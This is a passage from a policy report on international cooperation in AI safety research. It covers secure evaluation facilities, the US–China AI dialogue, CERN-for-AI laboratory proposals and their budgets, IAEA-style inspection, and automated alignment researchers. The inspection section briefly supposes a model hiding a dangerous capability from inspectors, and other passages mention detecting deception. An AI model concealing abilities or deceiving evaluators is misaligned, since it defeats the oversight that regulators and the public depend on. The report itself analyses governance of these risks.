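The institute can partly remedy this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the question file before the test. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone who later receives the questions can use it to confirm that they are the original ones, although it doesn't show whether the questions are good. Another partial remedy is for a second institute to write its own secret questions by the same method. If both sets rank the models in the same order, the result is unlikely to depend on a few faulty questions, but a weakness in the method would affect both sets.

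Staged publication releases the general finding first and the details later. Security researchers commonly do this when they discover a software flaw, to give the maker time to repair it. Until the details are released, other researchers have to trust the finding without knowing whether the details would weaken it.

The delay also makes checking a result less useful, because models improve quickly. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in early 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, after a six-month delay, the newest models could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long, and a check of the original result would concern a model that few people still worried about.

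A third possibility is a secure facility, where outsiders can run approved analyses without taking the data or the model away. Statistical agencies let researchers study confidential tax and health records this way. For AI, a visiting researcher might submit a program that examines a model's internal workings. The host would check the program, run it on its own computers and release only the results it considered safe.

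Such a facility protects weights and personal data while allowing much deeper research than only putting questions to the model. But visitors need approval for each new analysis, so they cannot freely follow up a surprising result. Readers cannot see which analyses the host refused, and they have to trust that the host did not substitute a safer model for the one it claimed to use.

Between rivals, that last problem is the most serious. An American laboratory may be willing to trust a British host, but the American and Chinese governments are unlikely to accept each other's word about what is running on a computer. Verification research could help, for example by giving visitors a way to confirm a model's identity without copying it. Bucknall and colleagues consider this research easier to share, and if it succeeded, it would make some of the harder evaluations possible.

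### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue in September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements that the countries will exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American statement calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

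According to China's Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue, and they held the first round during trade talks on 20–23 September. The forum is new, but American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.

The published terms offer no direct support for research, such as joint studies, a common fund, data exchange or access to models, and they give no role to either country's AI safety institutions. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to include technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might already be close to the most the current relationship allows.

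The incident channel could still become useful to researchers. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that without notification there will be no record of cases, and without cases nobody can learn how the risks develop. But a hotline lets officials reassure each other during a crisis, perhaps in secret. Researchers would benefit only if the governments also kept comparable records and released some of them.

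The channel also needs rules that did not exist when the two sides announced it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that technical staff could do this work through existing safety institutions. Agreeing on the threshold would be a small joint task of the kind that Bucknall and colleagues consider suitable for rivals.

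In November, before a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This is the closest the US-China dialogue has come to research. Each side could describe how it designs a test without revealing its questions or results, but this is much less informative than testing the same model together.

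After the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. In the same week, the United States introduced its new restrictions on remote access to chips. The two governments were evidently willing to discuss shared dangers while making it harder for their researchers to use the same computers.

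*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the next round of the China-US dialogue on AI would take place on 27 November. A published definition of an AI incident, or a jointly written guide to testing models, would be the dialogue's first output that researchers outside the two governments could use.

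## Proposals for an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly proposed a "CERN for AI" at the 2017 AI for Good summit in Geneva, according to the security policy centre GCSP. Researchers, think tanks and politicians have since used the phrase for very different plans, covering at least four kinds of institution. The Simon Institute has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that carry the label.

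| Plan | What the institution would do | What it would need most |
|---|---|---|
| Safety laboratory | Study how to build, understand and test safe AI systems | Access to the most capable models |
| European competitor | Train models that rival those of the leading American and Chinese companies | Huge computing clusters and engineers who have run them |
| Shared computing for scientists | Let university researchers run projects too large for their own machines | Processors, and staff to help users |
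| Single international developer | Take over the development of the most advanced AI | The consent of the leading companies and their governments |

A design that suits one of these plans may not suit another. University scientists can share processors spread over many countries, but a laboratory competing with OpenAI needs them in a few places. A safety laboratory might not need to train a large model if companies let it study theirs.

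### How the idea reached European politics

Some early proposals concerned AI research in general. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford University, argued for a Multilateral AI Research Institute. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, later observed that no single global institution coordinated research on safer AI, and that proposals for a research coalition inspired by CERN were becoming more prominent.

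The idea entered mainstream politics in 2024, when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN." The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, responded with a much more ambitious plan. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, complained that earlier proposals had focused narrowly on the use of AI in science and academia. They wanted a laboratory that could build some of the world's best models.

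Their centre published the main argument and a budget in 2024. It published a detailed blueprint in January 2025, about a week after OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $100 billion in American data centres.

### The Centre for Future Generations blueprint

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a laboratory for "trustworthy general-purpose AI" with four areas of work. Foundational research would try to explain what happens inside AI models and to design systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour. Scaling programmes would apply promising methods to large models. The other two areas are hardware and applications, such as managing electricity grids.

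The laboratory would have to spend at least 25% of its computing and staff budgets on foundational research, because the money might otherwise go to work that produces quick results. This is a useful safeguard, but it leaves up to three-quarters of them for building models, products and hardware. Petropoulos and colleagues also want the laboratory to improve Europe's competitiveness and security from the start. It would therefore serve both safety and industrial policy, and these aims could conflict whenever a safer method was slower to sell.

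**Membership.** The founders would be countries in the European Union and European Economic Area, plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay more, vote and have access to sensitive work. Partial members could join only the less sensitive programmes. Votes could depend partly on how much each country invests, whereas each CERN member has one vote. The plan gives no founding role to the United States or China, where most of the leading AI developers are.

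Much of the laboratory would work like ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. A programme director would spend three months refining a plan before a panel of outside experts, then award grants to universities and companies for five to seven years. The laboratory would keep work in-house if it was sensitive or needed one team to stay together. This division is consistent with the experience of the American university projects, which suffered when separate institutions had to integrate their work but did not coordinate enough.

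The laboratory would also employ "systems engineers" to look for connections between programmes. If researchers hesitate to develop a new kind of algorithm because no chip can run it efficiently, and chip designers see no demand for such a chip, these engineers could bring the two groups together. DARPA spent 7–9% of its research budget on comparable staff in 2017. The Alignment Project funds 60 separate teams but has nobody in this role.

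*CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, calls for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI processors, housed on one to five campuses with fast connections between them. Researchers would work together at a separate site, because it is often hard to recruit scientists to places that suit data centres.

The same report divides the laboratory into two security tiers, using a five-level scale from the American think tank RAND. Most research would take place at levels 1 and 2, which protect against amateurs and opportunistic professionals. The upper tier would handle dangerous models and sensitive defensive work at level 3 or 4. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the best state hackers, and level 5 their top-priority ones. The upper tier would also house a unit to assess AI risks and warn governments.

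Juijn and colleagues say that a project costing billions should expect attacks with budgets of about $1 million to $10 million. That seems optimistic, because a government that could save billions by stealing a model would have good reason to spend more than $10 million on the theft. They do allow for level 5 later, when the models become more valuable.

At first, the laboratory would release its models for anyone to download. If a model became too dangerous for that, selected companies could license its weights in exchange for funding. The laboratory would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and let customers use those models only through its own computers. Members might own shares and receive part of the income, on terms that favour smaller countries. These rules are reasonable, but they make the laboratory less open as its work becomes more important. They also give its members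 a financial interest in selling models whose risks the laboratory is supposed to judge.

### A budget dominated by computing

Juijn and colleagues estimated the cost at €31.5 billion for 2025–2028, which they rounded to a range of €30–35 billion.

| Item | Cost in € billion | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 13 | 200,000 at about €65,000 each |
| Connections between them | 5 | A percentage of the price of the chips |
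| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 6.5 | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Staff | 4.5 | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Energy | 1.5 | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | 1 | Maintenance and governance |

The energy assumptions actually give a cost of about €0.9 billion, but the difference hardly affects the total. Computing, including its buildings and electricity, accounts for more than four-fifths of the budget. A safety laboratory that studied other people's models could therefore cost far less, even with the same salaries.

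The annual cost would be €10.5 billion, about 26 times the estimated cost of the Large Hadron Collider, which is roughly €400 million a year. The collider has run for many years, but Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts four years on average, so the members would face another large bill for processors soon after the first three years.

The estimate is also out of date, because it covers what a laboratory would have needed to compete with leading companies by 2026. Even then, Google had ordered 400,000 of the same superchips, as well as millions of its own processors, and Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. A laboratory that started now would probably need a larger budget to reach the same position.

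### What the European Union has funded

The EU has paid for parts of this plan but has not founded the laboratory. In 2024 the Commission announced €800 million over three years for AI equipment at EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. That is about a fortieth of the proposed laboratory's budget. At the time, EuroHPC's eight supercomputers had some 32,000 AI chips, most of an older generation. Under the rules for the "AI Factories" that the new money supported, the largest factory could buy about 5,000 of the superchips.

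In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, which was meant to include a €20 billion fund for much larger computing centres called gigafactories. At the time, the EU only hoped to raise this money, largely with private investors. GCSP lists InvestAI among the projects that have relied on the CERN analogy. In November 2025 the Commission launched RAISE, a €107 million pilot to help scientists share computing, data and expertise. The EU has also supported consortia that build language models, including those behind OpenEuroLLM and the planned EUROPA model.

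Most of this is shared computing for scientists and companies. Such programmes can help many more people than one laboratory would and let more countries host facilities, but they do not create a permanent staff with a common research plan.

Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University and Morten Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, consider the EU's initiatives inadequate for this reason. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises their case, which draws on a CAIRNE report of December 2025. They want one publicly governed centre that brings together researchers, computing and a long-term public commitment, and they warn against diluting or repackaging the idea of a CERN for AI.

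Hoos and Irgens want the laboratory to be founded by treaty, as CERN was. Petropoulos and colleagues reject a treaty because it would take too long to negotiate, and prefer a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can set up under its existing law. EuroHPC has this form and started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. But by the end of 2023 it had only 36 staff, according to EU auditors, because it struggled to recruit specialists. A Joint Undertaking would probably open sooner, but a treaty would make it harder for governments to stop paying when their priorities changed. Reliable funding may matter as much as a quick start, because the laboratory would have to replace its main equipment every few years.

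### One developer for the whole world

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, describes a different laboratory, in which companies and countries would gradually merge their most advanced work into one civilian project. It would begin with the United States, its allies, and countries that make essential chipmaking equipment, and eventually include everyone. He thinks the question of China's participation must be addressed soon.

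The order of the work is central to his plan:

1. The members develop chips and data centres secure enough to protect a model against the best-equipped governments, which is level 5 on the RAND scale.
2. They pool their safety research, test each other's models and agree on rules for building more powerful ones.
3. They combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to develop AI far beyond human intelligence.
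4. They distribute the benefits, for example by giving people remote access or releasing weaker models.

Brundage argues that today the best security engineer and the best safety researcher may work for different companies, and neither may work for the one with the most powerful model. Merging the companies' projects would let both work on the same system and remove the pressure to release a model before a rival does. An earlier proposal, the Multilateral AGI Consortium, would go further by making it illegal for anyone else to work on the most advanced AI.

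The danger is that whoever controlled the only leading project would have enormous power. Brundage wants many governments and the public to share decisions about a system that one organisation builds, and suggests choosing some decision-makers at random. CERN is a partial precedent because many states govern one accelerator. But a state might gain a great deal by seizing control of a superhuman AI system, whereas it would gain little from seizing the accelerator.

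Brundage presents his plan as a sketch and says that the lack of a detailed proposal is the biggest obstacle to support. His plan is not fully independent of the European blueprint, since he commented on a draft of the blueprint and one of its authors commented on his essay.

### How well the comparison with CERN holds up

Physicists cooperate at CERN partly because nobody else has a machine like the Large Hadron Collider. AI processors are expensive, but companies and governments can buy or rent them elsewhere, subject to export controls. Juijn and colleagues point out that if the laboratory failed, the EU could recover most of its investment in infrastructure by renting out the clusters. The market for computing power therefore lowers the financial risk, but it would also allow a member to leave and continue similar work without the laboratory.

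The nearest equivalent to CERN's accelerator would be access to several companies' unreleased models, including their weights. Almost no outside researcher can get this access alone. A laboratory that obtained it would have something to offer even its richest members without needing the world's largest computing cluster.

AI safety researchers agree less than CERN's physicists did about what to study and how. The blueprint would therefore fund several competing approaches, and its designers would be satisfied if only about a tenth of the programmes met their goals. Funding several approaches avoids the early commitment to one disputed plan that damaged the Human Brain Project. It also weakens the case for a single laboratory, because a fund can support competing approaches without managing them together. The laboratory's in-house teams and systems engineers would have to produce enough combined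 work to justify its extra cost.

Separate groups can easily write tests or study different parts of a model, but training one large model is very hard to divide because the processors constantly exchange data, and long distances between them slow the work. Juijn and colleagues therefore reject a plan to give every country a share of the computers. Governments might still demand a share, as ITER's members did with the reactor. The blueprint would spread grants and some computing sites across Europe to try to satisfy them, which may be enough if governments accept that most countries will not host a large cluster.

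A laboratory that built frontier models would find it hard to keep CERN's duty to publish. A safety laboratory could publish more, such as general methods for detecting deception, though it would still have to protect the models it borrowed.

The greatest uncertainty is whether companies will cooperate. The blueprint gives them advisory roles in the hope that they will provide money, data and staff. Companies that sell chips, cloud computing or medicines could well benefit, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have little reason to reveal their methods to a publicly funded competitor. To succeed, the laboratory would also have to recruit some of their best engineers, and the blueprint's average staff cost of €500,000 a year reflects how expensive that is expected to be.

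Brundage offers the leading companies better reasons to join. A company might prefer a shared project to harsh regulation or nationalisation, and could begin with a small commitment. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, wait for a rival to do the same, and then raise its share to 3%. Contracts could take effect only once enough others had signed. But trade secrets are much harder to exchange than small amounts of computing power, because a company cannot take a secret back once it has shared it. The companies would probably also need exemptions from competition law.

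The CERN model therefore suits a safety laboratory with privileged access to models better than a new competitor. It suits a single world developer only formally, because the leading companies and governments would have to give up far more than CERN's members did.

### Should an inspection body come first?

Some supporters of international regulation regard all these plans as a distraction. They think the main problem is that nobody can force developers to take precautions, and more research would not change that. The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives this view some support, because it says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. The critics want governments to agree on "red lines", meaning capabilities or uses that no developer may allow, and then create an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards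 and inspects nuclear sites.

They also think that the politically realistic versions of a CERN for AI would do little for safety. A new European laboratory would probably lag behind the leading companies, which could ignore its safer methods. A project that merged those companies and slowed them down might help, but the companies would resist it. Even a much smaller European company might refuse to join.

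Inspectors need something they can reliably measure. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium, physical materials with well-understood properties. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* argues that AI is intangible and much harder to safeguard, and that private companies dominate the field. An AI inspector might have to establish whether a model can help someone make a weapon, whether it is hiding that ability, and whether it is the same model the company actually uses. Researchers cannot yet do all of this reliably. If governments set a limit that nobody can measure, a developer could exceed it and plausibly deny it.

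It is not clear from history that a treaty should come before an institution. The IAEA opened in 1957, 11 years before countries began to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose safeguards it now verifies. An AI agency could likewise begin with modest tasks and learn how to inspect while governments negotiated stronger rules.

Haydn Belfield's design, published by the Future of Life Institute (2024), combines an international agency with a CERN for AI. The agency would monitor large computing clusters, and only countries that accepted its rules could import enough chips to build them. The CERN for AI would train the most advanced models in one facility and share them under the agency's supervision. The import rule would give countries a strong reason to join, which the laboratory alone could not do. It would also require the main chip-producing countries to agree, and to keep agreeing when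 a rule hurt their own companies.

This reply justifies paying for research into tests and verification alongside negotiations, but not spending €30 billion on a new developer of AI models. Governments could also immediately require precautions that do not depend on a scientific breakthrough, such as reporting serious incidents and protecting model weights.

### Would a shared laboratory speed up AI?

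A laboratory that aimed to make AI safer could also make it more powerful. Brundage expects faster progress in the third step of his plan. If five companies with equal computing power pooled it to train one model, they could use up to five times as much as any of them could alone, although the model would not necessarily be five times as capable. The companies would also learn each other's methods, and could move computers from safety research to work on capabilities.

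He defends the plan by arguing that a project far ahead of everyone else could stop when a test went badly without losing its lead. Companies that are only slightly ahead of each other fear losing their place if they pause. But his plan would have to create that lead first, and the project would lose much of its freedom to pause if a strong country stayed outside. Brundage acknowledges that outside competitors would limit how long it could wait. Members might also find it hard to stop at the end of the second step, after spending years and billions preparing for the third.

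This objection is harder to answer for the European blueprint because its laboratory would have no such lead. The laboratory would add another developer to the race that Juijn and colleagues say encourages companies to neglect safety. Its models would also be free to download at first, so others could build on them. In its favour, the laboratory would answer to governments instead of shareholders and would explore safety methods that companies neglect. Whether these benefits outweighed the extra competition would depend on how firmly its members resisted commercial pressure.

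A laboratory that only studied existing models would carry less risk, but some would remain because a better understanding of how a model reasons could help someone build a more capable one. The members could reduce the risk by using the founding agreement to bar the laboratory from training frontier models, and by reviewing sensitive methods before publication.

### If AI systems do the research

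These proposals assume that human researchers are scarce and among the main resources worth pooling. This may become less true if AI systems can do more of the research. Brundage includes automated safety researchers in the second step of his plan, partly so that people can practise supervising them before AI becomes more powerful.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study comparing automated alignment researchers with 28 people. Such a comparison can indicate whether software could take over some human work, but not whether several institutions would achieve more by sharing automated researchers than by using them separately, which is the comparison that matters for an international laboratory. With only 28 people, a few unusually strong or weak researchers can also affect the result. Success on a well-defined problem does not guarantee success at choosing which problem to study, or at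 noticing that a measure of safety has become misleading.

If automated researchers become reliable, one team could run many copies of them without negotiating with more institutions. A consortium would then gain less from adding staff for routine coding or experiments. The savings might be small, because staff account for only a seventh of the European laboratory's budget, and automated researchers would themselves need computing power.

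Other contributions would become more valuable. Outside teams would need access to the AI systems that do the research, and the companies that own them could refuse. People would also have to check many more results. Copies of one model may repeat the same mistake, so agreement between a thousand of them could be weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that use different models and methods. Several institutions could usefully share this checking, much as ATLAS and CMS searched separately for the Higgs boson. They could also supply knowledge that the model lacks, such as how fraud works in a particular country.

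Automation makes the allocation of computing power more important too. The same processors can run automated research on safety or on capabilities, and can switch between them faster than a human interpretability specialist could change fields. Brundage expects some of them to move from safety to capabilities. The blueprint's 25% minimum for foundational research applies to computing as well as staff, but members would need to monitor how the processors were used to know whether the laboratory was meeting it.
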